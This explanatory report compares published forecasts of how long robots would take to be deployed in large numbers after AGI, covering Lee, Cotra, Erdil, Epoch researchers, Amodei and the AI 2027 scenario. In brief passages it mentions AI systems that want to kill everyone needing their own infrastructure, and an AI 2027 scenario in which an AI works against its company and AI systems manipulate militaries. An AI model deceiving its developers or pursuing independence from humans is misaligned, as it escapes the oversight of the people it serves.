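# How long after AGI would robots be deployed in large numbers? The longer published estimates

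## What the lag measures and why published figures are hard to compare

The lag is the time between the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the point at which robots do physical work in large numbers. AGI is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the mental work people do in nearly every field. Before AI did much of the world's physical work, companies would still have to design capable robots, build them by the million and persuade other companies and households to use them. Some forecasters expect the lag to last a decade or more, others a few years. Few published figures measure it directly, though, and much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different periods.

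The lag matters most obviously for jobs, because during it AI would compete with accountants and programmers but hardly with roofers. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that industries heavy in physical labour make up more than a quarter of US GDP. Economic growth also depends on the lag, because an economy with unlimited cheap thinking but no extra physical labour can build only so many houses and power stations. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, observes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems that wanted to kill everyone would first need to run their own mines, chip factories and power plants to survive. Robots could also make it easier to hold power by force, since a ruler with enough of them would no longer depend on the willingness of human soldiers and police to obey. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei,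 who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists the seizure of power by a dictator or a rogue company among the main dangers of advanced AI.

### Where forecasters start the clock

AGI has no settled meaning. Here it means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely at a computer. This definition deliberately excludes physical work, because including it would define away the lag being measured. Teleoperation, in which a person at a desk steers a robot somewhere else, is an important borderline case. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to Amodei that people can learn to do this with current robots but AI models can't, at least not productively. AGI would by definition have this skill if teleoperation counts as remote work, but might arrive without it otherwise.

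Other people measure the lag from different starting points. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Cotra quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear whether laying bricks counts. Amodei avoids the term and talks about "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing robots through a computer and could in theory design new ones. That is a much higher bar than remote work at an ordinary professional's level. When Amodei told Patel that robotics would be revolutionized but to "maybe tack on another year or two", he was answering a question about what follows AI of that kind, and he gave no number of robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Luisa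 Rodriguez interviewed, starts later still, at superintelligence, and expects a robot economy within months of it. These short intervals can be consistent with longer ones measured from AGI, because they start later.

The large surveys of AI researchers use yet another starting point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because this includes physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery, capable robots would already have been designed by then, and only building and spreading them would remain. The difference between the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence and a date for robots therefore doesn't measure the lag from remote-work AI.

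Some definitions of AGI already assume a lag. Second Thoughts once defined AGI in a way that assumed highly capable robots would follow knowledge-work AI "within a few years at most", so its AGI date depends on that guess. When a reader asked how plausible the assumption was, Second Thoughts cited recent progress in robot software, the help that AI itself could give, and the heavy investment that would follow once the goal looked reachable, then called all of it handwaving.

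People also change what they mean by AGI partway through a conversation. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a panel whose speakers forecast that within five years AI would be able to do everything the best human experts can, and that it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on saying that AGI more or less exists already. She estimated in a later Planned Obsolescence post that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

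### Where they stop it

The end points vary even more. The earliest is the first useful general robot, a machine that can do a wide range of physical jobs acceptably. A million such robots would be a large industry but a small fraction of the world's workforce. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, puts the end point at 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Cotra's end point in the same debate is "self-sufficient AI", a population of AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. That requires machines to do every physical job in the chain from quartz mine to power station, but not jobs such as cutting hair or looking after toddlers.

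A forecast's definition of arrival can also include a price. Steve Newman's *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023) discusses a paper that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 1%. That estimate was for human-level robots in mass quantities at under $25 an hour, so readers who took it as a forecast about software misread it.

Mass deployment here means at least tens of millions of robots doing general physical work. For comparison, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Factory robot arms that repeat a fixed motion don't count, however many there are. Today's humanoid robots don't count either. Cotra's understanding is that companies make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and she grants that they are not very useful yet.

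A forecast of ten years or more from AGI to mass deployment is a long estimate, and one of about five years or less is a short one.

### What fills the time

Mass deployment requires three kinds of work. Somebody has to learn to build and control a capable robot. Factories then have to raise yearly output from thousands of robots to millions, which is the production ramp. Firms, households and regulators also have to accept the robots and rearrange their work around them, which economists call diffusion.

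It helps to put dates on this. Call the date of AGI *A*, the date of the first general robot worth copying in bulk *R*, and the date of mass deployment *M*. Then

lag = *M* − *A* = (*R* − *A*) + (*M* − *R*).

The second bracket covers most of the production ramp and the diffusion. The first covers any learning still needed after AGI, and Cotra and Lee disagree about its length. Cotra leans towards thinking that today's robots are limited mainly by their software. If so, AGI would supply most of what is missing, and *R* might fall close to *A*. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from ready. He points to the touch and precision of the human hand, and to repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth copying, however good its software. On his view, *R* − *A* could be many years.

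How long diffusion takes depends heavily on whose adoption is being measured. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, since AI firms are already automating what they can. Newman, considering the whole economy, notes that many industries still relied on fax machines in 2023 and expects that adoption could take decades in some of them. Both could be right and still report very different lags for the same technology.

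Adding up the three parts would overstate the total, because they overlap. A company can enlarge its factory while its engineers are still fixing the hands, and it can sign up customers while the factory grows. None of this has to wait for AGI, either. Suppose the industry makes 10,000 robots a year and needs to make 10 million. That takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. If AGI arrives after five doublings, only five years of the ramp fall inside the lag. But production can grow this way before AGI only if the early robots find buyers, and Lee worries that they may not.

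The lag could even be negative. The definition of AGI requires AI to do essentially all remote work, and the last few remote jobs might be hard to automate. If robot makers got machines into tens of millions of workplaces while AI still failed at some kinds of desk work, mass deployment would come before AGI. Few people forecast this, but *R* − *A* and *M* − *A* are differences between two dates, so either could be negative.

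### One forecast, three lags

Here is an invented example. Imagine a forecaster who commits to a single, complete picture of the future:

| Year | What happens (invented) |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI can do most knowledge work |
| 2030 | AI can do essentially all remote work |
| 2033 | A company sells the first general robot worth copying in bulk |
| 2035 | One million such robots are at work |
| 2042 | Fifty million are at work |
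| 2045 | Machines can do every physical job better and more cheaply than people |

Three journalists report different lags from the same forecast. One counts from AGI to the first million robots and reports 5 years (2030 to 2035). Another uses the definitions above and reports 12 (2030 to 2042). A third counts from when AI could do most knowledge work to when no physical job is out of reach, and reports 17 (2028 to 2045). Starting from high-level machine intelligence gives a lag of minus 3 years, because the fifty millionth robot starts work in 2042 but machines can't do every physical task until 2045.

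### A late date is not a long lag

Many figures cited for a slow arrival of robots are dates or distances from today. Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI, for instance, counts from the present, so it includes the time until AGI. A forecast of AGI in 2050 and mass deployment in 2052 has a lag of two years, while a forecast of AGI in 2027 and mass deployment in 2042 has a lag of fifteen years, even though both of its dates are earlier.

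If anything, the lag should be shorter if AGI arrives late, because manufacturers would have had more years to improve robot hands, build factories and find customers. So scepticism about AI progress does not in itself support a long estimate, and in some cases it supports a short one.

Subtracting one published median from another does not reliably give the median lag, even when both come from the same person. In another invented case, a forecaster sees a 40% chance of AGI in 2030 with robots in 2050, a 30% chance of AGI in 2040 with robots in 2042, and a 30% chance of AGI in 2060 with robots in 2062. Her median dates are 2040 for AGI and 2050 for robots, which are ten years apart. But she sees a 60% chance that the lag is two years, so her median lag is two years. Subtraction is even less reliable when the medians come from different groups of people, who may mean different things by AGI.

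### How far AI is from the starting point

On the remote-work definition, AGI has not arrived. The most direct measurement is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in all. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent at the launch in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5 (The Decoder reports 16.1%).

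That is a sixfold rise, but more than four in five projects are still undone. The center's staff displayed three of Fable 5's deliverables and judged that a client would accept none of them as finished. Freelance projects are easier than many remote jobs in one respect, because each has a written brief and ends in a file, while many remote employees spend their weeks on work that nobody has written down. A score of 100% would therefore be strong evidence of AGI in the remote-work sense, but would not quite establish it.

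The length of task that AI can handle has grown quickly, but this trend alone does not give a date for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) said 2028. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and METR added a newer model before the survey closed. Task length may be a poor guide outside software, since the Center for AI Safety found that an AI's success rate on its freelance projects does not fall as the human working time rises. Current models finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot yet transcribe music, which is quick for a professional.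 Eight-hour software tasks in 2030 or 2028 would therefore not by themselves mean AGI in that year.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI agents still trailed people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which she thought explained their weakness on long, open-ended projects. A month later, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on on-the-job learning but might not need to solve it. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He says the best attempts to measure it are still odd experiments, such as a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

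## Forecasters who expect a long lag, or are cited for one

Timothy B. Lee clearly expects a long lag. Ege Erdil and Amodei also come up in this argument, but neither has forecast a long lag. Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, has published a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, which is when the lag starts. Amodei discusses physical bottlenecks at length but adds only a year or two for robots.

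### Lee's ten to twenty years

Lee's most specific figure is for the time between *R*, the first robot worth copying, and *M*, mass deployment. In Cotra and Lee's debate, he says that getting from a prototype with all the characteristics of a human to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots looks like "a 10- to 20-year process". That is a long estimate for only part of the lag, since it excludes any time between AGI and the prototype. His endpoint is also higher than tens of millions of robots, but if output doubles every year, multiplying the number of robots by ten takes only a little over three years.

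Lee comes closer to a figure for the whole lag when Cotra asks about a weaker milestone. She imagines a thousand unskilled people keeping a population of AI systems running, wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, but he agrees that something like this could come much sooner than full self-sufficiency. If people were willing, he says, an AI model could run a whole society "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything humans can do at a reasonable cost. An AI that makes all of a society's high-level decisions is probably at or past AGI, so this decade is close to an estimate of the lag. But it ends when robots *can* do everything cheaply, whether or not anybody has built many of them. Adding the 10 to 20 years to it would double-count the work of making robots cheap and durable.

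Lee's dates fit a lag of this length. He thinks 20 years is the earliest that self-sufficient AI sounds plausible, with less than a 10% chance that it arrives by then and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does. Yet Cotra recalls a tweet in which he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years and lacked only the bodies. Suppose "wouldn't be surprised" means a 30% chance, a number he did not give. Even if all of his 10% fell within that 30%, self-sufficiency would still be more than 20 years away in at least two thirds of the cases where AI has the mental abilities within 10 years, a gap of over ten years. Self-sufficiency is much harder than mass deployment, though, so his lag to tens of millions of robots could be shorter.

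### Cotra's replies

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. She and Lee disagree partly about robot bodies and software, as described above, but mostly about what happens once a decent robot exists.

Lee's general intuition comes from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread more slowly than he expected. His main worry about humanoid robots is durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years. Durability can matter more than the purchase price. In an invented example, a robot that costs $50,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years has a purchase cost of $2.50 an hour. If it breaks down every 80 hours and each repair costs $1,000, repairs add $12.50 an hour, and halving the robot's price would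 lower the total only from $15 to $13.75 an hour.

Cotra supposes that everyone agrees robot bodies are good enough, and that factories make 1,000 robots one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. Shouldn't forecasters then extrapolate the doubling, she asks, as they could with solar panels or batteries? Lee accepts this for manufacturing, where costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but not for repairs. Nobody could predict how long self-driving software would take to get from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%, and he expects robot reliability to be just as hard to forecast.

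Cotra's example also supports her view less than it might seem to. Starting from 1,000 robots a year, output would have to double 16 to 17 times to reach 100 million a year, which is within Lee's range. Starting from 10,000 a year, ten doublings would bring the total ever built to about 20 million. So even if today's robot bodies were good enough, doubling output every year would only just achieve mass deployment within her ten years.

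The two also disagree about the work left over when robots have done most of a job. Lee lists mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot may manage 99% of such a task, but a person still has to be there for the rest. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to do the remaining work for millions of robots. Lee doesn't believe it, because that work is scattered all over the world, and a person in Taiwan can't help at a mine in Chile. He also expects companies to keep buying simpler machines, bolted to the floor, and to pay someone to bring them parts. If he is right, few firms will want humanoid robots, and the doubling in Cotra's example may not start.

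Cotra expects physical work to be automated in much the same way as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with special-purpose software. Later, AI companies automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, by training models on a very broad range of material. She thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining physical jobs in a similar way. The analogy depends on her view that software is the main thing holding robots back.

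Lee's point about leftover work is a stronger argument against self-sufficient AI than against mass deployment. Fifty million general-purpose robots that each needed human help with 1% of the job would count as mass deployment, but AI would still depend on people. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

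His argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down, has the same limit. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that AI companies would already have trained their systems on this knowledge, since automating those workers would be profitable, and that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

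Lee isn't sure that replacing a factory's staff would be very profitable. It would save some salaries, but he doubts it would make the factory run dramatically faster. Cotra replies that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, so the profit would come from building more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that construction is limited by a lack of expertise rather than a lack of workers. Either way, robots could be deployed in large numbers while human workers are still around, and robot makers could hire those workers, film them and ask them questions. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to doubt early self-sufficiency, but a weaker reason to expect a long lag.

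Lee's most speculative reason is that steel and plastic may be the wrong materials for robots. Aeroplanes beat birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Human fingers heal after a cut, and nobody knows how to manufacture anything similar. Matching the human body might take a different kind of technology and decades of development.

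Cotra uses the same possibility to argue for speed. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research and produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, without needing humanoid robots. Her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI covers this path as well as the robot one. It also counts from 2026 rather than from AGI, so it doesn't measure the lag after AGI.

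### Three former Epoch researchers with long waits for AGI

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have made forecasts that differ by decades, so it matters who made each one. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett have left Epoch. Erdil and Besiroglu went on to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a chance of around 30% that this happens within 10. He starts with the money Americans earn in jobs they could do from home, about $7.4 trillion a year, and scales this up to roughly $20 trillion for the world. He then estimates when AI revenue might reach that level, using the sales of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, as a guide. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, so reaching $20 trillion takes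 between seven and eight doublings, or seven to eight years at one doubling a year.

Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after the dotcom boom. In his middle forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. By a rough calculation, if the first doubling takes nine months, the first seven take about 20 years and the eighth takes another nine years. Small changes in the assumed slowdown therefore move his date by many years, although any steady slowdown puts it well after the date given by simple extrapolation.

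He also doubts two common arguments for speed. One is that AI will rapidly improve its own software. Researchers need computing power and data for their experiments as well as ideas, so he gives only about a 10% chance that progress in AI algorithms speeds up tenfold within a decade without a big increase in chips. The other is that AI workers will be very cheap to run. Erdil expects that replacing all remote workers will at first take at least as much computing as those people's brains do. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years, and spending $10 trillion a year would give

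(3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³) ÷ (3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ operations per second.

He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion brains perform about 10²⁵, a tenth of that total. He treats this as a natural point for AI work to become more economically important than human work.

Erdil's forecasts have been getting shorter. In November 2023 he expected it to take about 40 years to develop AI that could do any job people can in principle do remotely. On an Epoch podcast with Barnett about a year and a half later, he said about 30 years and admitted that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he had predicted. When Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu in 2025, he chose 2045 for AI that could do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu's forecast was about five years, or 20%, shorter.

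All these numbers are dates for AGI, though Patel did relay Kokotajlo's question about when AI would have the robots and more physical power than people. Neither guest named a year. They objected to the idea of a separate AI economy, arguing that AI would do better to use existing supply chains and markets.

Their other remarks in that interview suggest that building robots in large numbers would take some time. Patel suggested that AI could go to the desert and build robot factories that build more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion in software alone, but he pointed out that chipmaking depends on materials from all over the world. He thinks a self-feeding industrial loop could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as one city in the desert. He and Besiroglu also stress learning by doing. Edison had to test many filaments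 for his light bulb, then build power stations and lines because American homes had no electricity. Besiroglu gave the example that nobody 20 years ago had a drawing of a 2025 solar panel, because manufacturers worked out the design by making panels.

The same two people think others exaggerate the obstacles to deployment. They expect the gains from automation to be so large that some countries will overcome regulation that would stop a less valuable technology. They also think AI needs the wider economy to grow with it, supplying chips, data and money. If so, much of the increase in production would happen before AGI, shortening the lag.

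Barnett was among the more optimistic forecasters at Epoch, with a median forecast of 10 to 15 years until AI has the capabilities that would allow very fast economic growth. He and Erdil expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary tasks, including physical ones, rather than from brilliant research. Barnett proposes assembling IKEA furniture as a test of robotic manipulation, since nearly everybody can do it and an ordinary factory robot can't. He and Erdil take this as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy.

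Erdil expected economic growth above 5% a year in about 35 years, five years after his date for AGI. Those five years can't be taken as the lag for robots either, because growth that fast might come before robots are common or well after.

### The current Epoch staff who expect about three years

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, give a short lag. In a podcast recorded in 2025, they describe what they see as the most likely course if current trends continue. AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person by 2034 (one speaker's guess) or 2035 (the other's). Robot building then takes about three years to produce results. By 2038 there are hundreds of millions to billions of robots, and by 2040 machines can replace nearly all human labour.

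Their starting point helps to explain the short gap. One of them counts fine motor control among the last cognitive tasks that AI will master. So at their starting point, AI can already control a good robot body, and only the hardware and factories remain. If AI could do all remote work a few years before it mastered motor control, the lag from AGI would be that much longer than three years.

They get to three years by multiplying spending by ten each year. If a robot costs $100,000, a hundred billion dollars buys a million robots, a trillion buys ten million, and ten trillion buys 100 million. One speaker points out that $10 trillion would still be an enormous sum to spend in a single year, even in 2035. It would also buy fewer robots than they forecast. A billion robots at that price would cost $100 trillion, about the world's annual economic output, so the price would have to fall a long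 way. They estimate that a humanoid robot that is worse than a human currently costs between $100,000 and $1 million. One of them also says that the world makes about 100,000 cars a year, but the real figure is in the tens of millions. A few hundred million robots is therefore as many machines as the whole car industry makes in several years, which makes three years look more ambitious than it sounded in the conversation.

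The two speakers disagree about how much AI itself could speed this up. One thinks that intelligence is no longer the problem at that point, but that building enough robots to match billions of workers takes time. The other thinks AI could lower costs by running huge numbers of experiments in parallel, and could give robot makers a far larger workforce by coaching unskilled people through factory jobs by phone or headset. The first speaker guesses that this coaching might raise robot output by 50% at most, because workers are hard to relocate and a factory has only so many machines. They agree more about investment, which could have some of the factories ready when the software is if investors see the robots coming and start early.

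Both call this a guess at the most likely scenario and say the exact sequence is very unlikely. The one who chose 2035 gives a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. One of them also puts the median perhaps a decade later than the scenario does. The lag would still be three years if everything happened ten years later, but thirteen if only the robots were delayed, and that forecaster doesn't say which is more likely.

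### Amodei's bottlenecks

Amodei is a reasonable person to cite for the idea that intelligence alone can't do everything quickly. At a World Economic Forum session in January 2026, he said that AI can't speed up every part of its own improvement, and gave chips, chip manufacturing and model training time as examples. A month later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why he wasn't buying far more computing power if AI as capable as a country of geniuses was so close. Amodei replied that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio 50 years after the vaccine. He said he had predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that clinical trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast". He added that even a popular coding tool has to get past a large company's lawyers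 and security staff before thousands of developers can use it.

He also expects limits on economic growth. The computing power that the AI industry builds roughly triples each year, and he doesn't believe the economy could grow nearly that fast. He repeated his earlier guess of 10 to 20% a year, and worried that Silicon Valley might grow at 50% while growth elsewhere hardly sped up.

He expects these bottlenecks to cause only short delays, though. He told Patel that he was about 90% sure of reaching his "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three. After that, he thinks the AI industry might need a year or two to earn trillions of dollars, which he could stretch to five years but was sceptical of doing. His caution about buying computing power reflects delays of the same size. He said that if Anthropic ordered a trillion dollars'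 worth a year for 2027 and demand arrived one year late, the company would go bankrupt.

His answer on robots is similar. AI might learn to control them by training on video games, simulated robots or computer screens and then generalizing, or it might learn on the job. It would also design better robots than people can. He expects the robotics industry to earn trillions of dollars as well, and robots to spread at the same fast but not instant pace. He said "another year or two" in this context.

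The word "another" suggests that he is adding this to the time AI in general needs to spread. On that reading, robots would take two to four years from the arrival of the country of geniuses, or at most seven if the general spread took the five years he doubts. His mention of revenue allows a rough estimate of the number of robots. At $100,000 each, a trillion dollars a year would buy ten million robots. At that rate, mass deployment would come within a few years, or sooner if robots were cheaper.

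Amodei's growth figure doesn't imply a long lag either. Sevilla and Edelman estimate that people in the US spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that need no physical presence, and one of them thinks that automating these tasks over a decade could bring growth to 10% a year without robots. The bottom of Amodei's range is therefore compatible with a long wait for robots, but the top is harder to reconcile with one, because an economy growing at 20% a year doubles in less than four years and would need much more building, mining and manufacturing.

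Amodei therefore agrees that physical bottlenecks exist but rejects a delay of ten years. He assumes that very capable AI would shorten the bottlenecks by designing the hardware as well as running it. His later starting point also shortens the interval. His answer to Patel was brief and gave no estimates of factory output, repair costs or the quality of robot hands, so it does little to rebut Lee. He also runs a company that sells AI, although commercial interest might equally have led him to promise robots sooner. His confidence comes partly from Anthropic's revenue, which he says has grown about tenfold a year for three years, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. That is much faster than the slowing growth Erdil assumed, but the revenue is still only about 0.05% of Erdil's $20 trillion.

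Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the stage with Amodei in January, also mentioned hardware as a possible limit on how fast AI can improve itself. But he counts working robots as part of AGI, so his AGI forecasts can't be used to estimate a lag in the sense used here. He separately forecast a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by 2030, but that forecast doesn't require robots or include a date for them.

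The figures cover the following intervals:

| Person | Start | End | Figure | A true lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Working prototype of a human-level robot | 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots | 10 to 20 years | Part of one; omits the time from AGI to the prototype |
| Lee | AI could run a society through willing humans | Robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost | "A decade or longer" | Nearly; the end is an ability, not a number of robots |
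| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years | No |
| Cotra | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI, by robots or another route | More likely than not within 10 years | No |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 20 years | No; this is a forecast of AGI |
| Besiroglu | 2025 | AI that can do everything a remote worker does | About five years, or 20%, sooner than Erdil's 2045 | No; this is a forecast of AGI |
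| Barnett | 2025 | AI capable of driving very fast growth | Median 10 to 15 years | No |
| Sevilla and Edelman | All cognitive tasks automated, 2034 or 2035 | Hundreds of millions to billions of robots, 2038 | About three years | Yes, and short |
| Amodei | "Country of geniuses" | Robotics industry earning trillions of dollars | "Another year or two", probably on top of one or two for AI in general | Roughly, and short; no number of robots |

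## Scenarios in which robots follow AGI within a few years

Sevilla and Edelman's three-year gap was a guess made in conversation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster scenario month by month, as a fictional history of an American AI company called OpenBrain. In one ending the company races against its Chinese rival, and in the other it slows down to make its AI safer. Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months of superintelligence, which he and his co-authors define as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

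### Robots in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain automates its own research before it turns to robots. By March 2027 its AI writes code better than the best human programmers. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model that is better than its typical employee and very useful for remote work. The scenario splits into two endings in October, when a committee votes on whether to keep using a newer AI that seems to be working against the company.

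| Date | If the company races | If the company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | A weaker but more transparent AI |
| February 2028 | | AI beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task; work on converting car plants begins |
| April 2028 | | Superintelligence |
| May 2028 | | New robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement |
| Mid-2028 | AI runs much of the economy | Projected output of a million robots a month |
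| End of 2028 | A million robots a month | |
| 2029 | Robots and factories overcrowd their zones | Robots become commonplace |

In the racing ending, American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual rules and let AI plan the construction. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay. The AI directs every detail of their building work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most make equipment for more factories.

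In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI designs the new robots at superhuman speed, so the delay comes from buying, assembling and moving equipment. The US builds about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that a company that bought and converted a tenth of the car plants might make 100,000 robots a month. By May 2028 a robot can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, but there are too few robots to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon gets them first.

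Strangely, robot output grows sooner in the ending where AI progress is slower. One figure is a projection and the other is an outcome, but the difference suggests that both were meant as rough illustrations. "Robot" here also includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that many of the machines don't move around.

### The lag in its own dates

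In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, about 17 months pass between the announcement of AGI and an output of a million robots a month. The paper doesn't give the total number of robots at work, but it can be estimated. *AI 2027* estimates that the economy of the zones would double in about a year if it were cut off from the rest of the world, and faster if it could trade. If robot output doubled every year from the end of 2028, factories would make about 17 million robots in 2029 and 35 million in 2030. The total would pass 20 million early in 2030, about two and a half years after the announcement. If only half of those machines did general physical work, their number would pass 20 million in the autumn of 2030, a little over three years after the announcement.

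The starting date for the lag is also debatable. In October 2027, AI does only a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although that may reflect slow adoption more than lack of ability. Counting from the arrival of superintelligence in December would shorten the lag by five months. Either way, superintelligence exists for nearly the whole period, so the scenario is a poor guide to how long robots would take if AI stayed at the level of a good remote worker for several years.

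### What the authors have said about pace

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. They think the progress they describe during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. They are even less sure about what follows, and compare predicting the strategy of AI systems more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

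Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, whose *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both had come to think the length of coding task AI can handle was doubling faster than they had assumed, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

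These forecasts concern coding and other mental work, and give no dates for robots. According to the update, however, events have been moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That figure comes from comparing the scenario with what had happened so far, mostly in software, so there is no particular reason for it to apply to everything in the racing ending. If it did, AGI would come around the autumn of 2028 and the lag would grow from two and a half years to about four.

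Slower AI progress could also shorten the lag. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a later scenario posted on LessWrong, household robots reach the stage of reliability and adoption in 2028–2030 that Waymo's driverless taxis had reached in 2025. This happens well before the scenario's AI takeoff.

### Why a coherent story is weak evidence about the odds

A scenario like this can show that the steps fit together. It describes a way to reach a million robots a month soon after AGI using existing factories and human workers, which some people might have thought physically impossible. It also gives numbers that other people can check.

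None of this shows how likely the route is. Suppose it needs superhuman engineers, huge investment, very fast conversion of factories and cooperative governments, and that each has a 70% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all four is 24%. The 70% is invented, and the real chances might be higher, because an AI that could design much better robots would attract investors and governments. Failure at one step might also lengthen the lag by only a year or two. Readers tend to find a story more convincing as it gets more detailed, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

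A scenario built from the most likely date for each step, whether towards AGI or robot deployment, also tends to be too early. A factory conversion that usually takes a year could take four, but it can't take less than zero, so the average time is longer than the most common one.

### Forethought's industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a rough research note about how quickly robots could build more robots, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It gives no calendar dates, but it argues that physical growth would start later than the growth in AI and run more slowly.

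Physical automation would start later because mental work is easier to automate. For example, the tasks in AI research are less varied than those in physical work. People leave many records of mental work, such as documents and meeting notes, while data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. An AI doing research on a computer also avoids most of the practical difficulties of working in the physical world.

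Physical growth would be slower partly because robot technology improves more slowly than AI. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. The other reason is that a company that has trained a powerful AI can immediately run millions of copies, but a company that had just developed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them.

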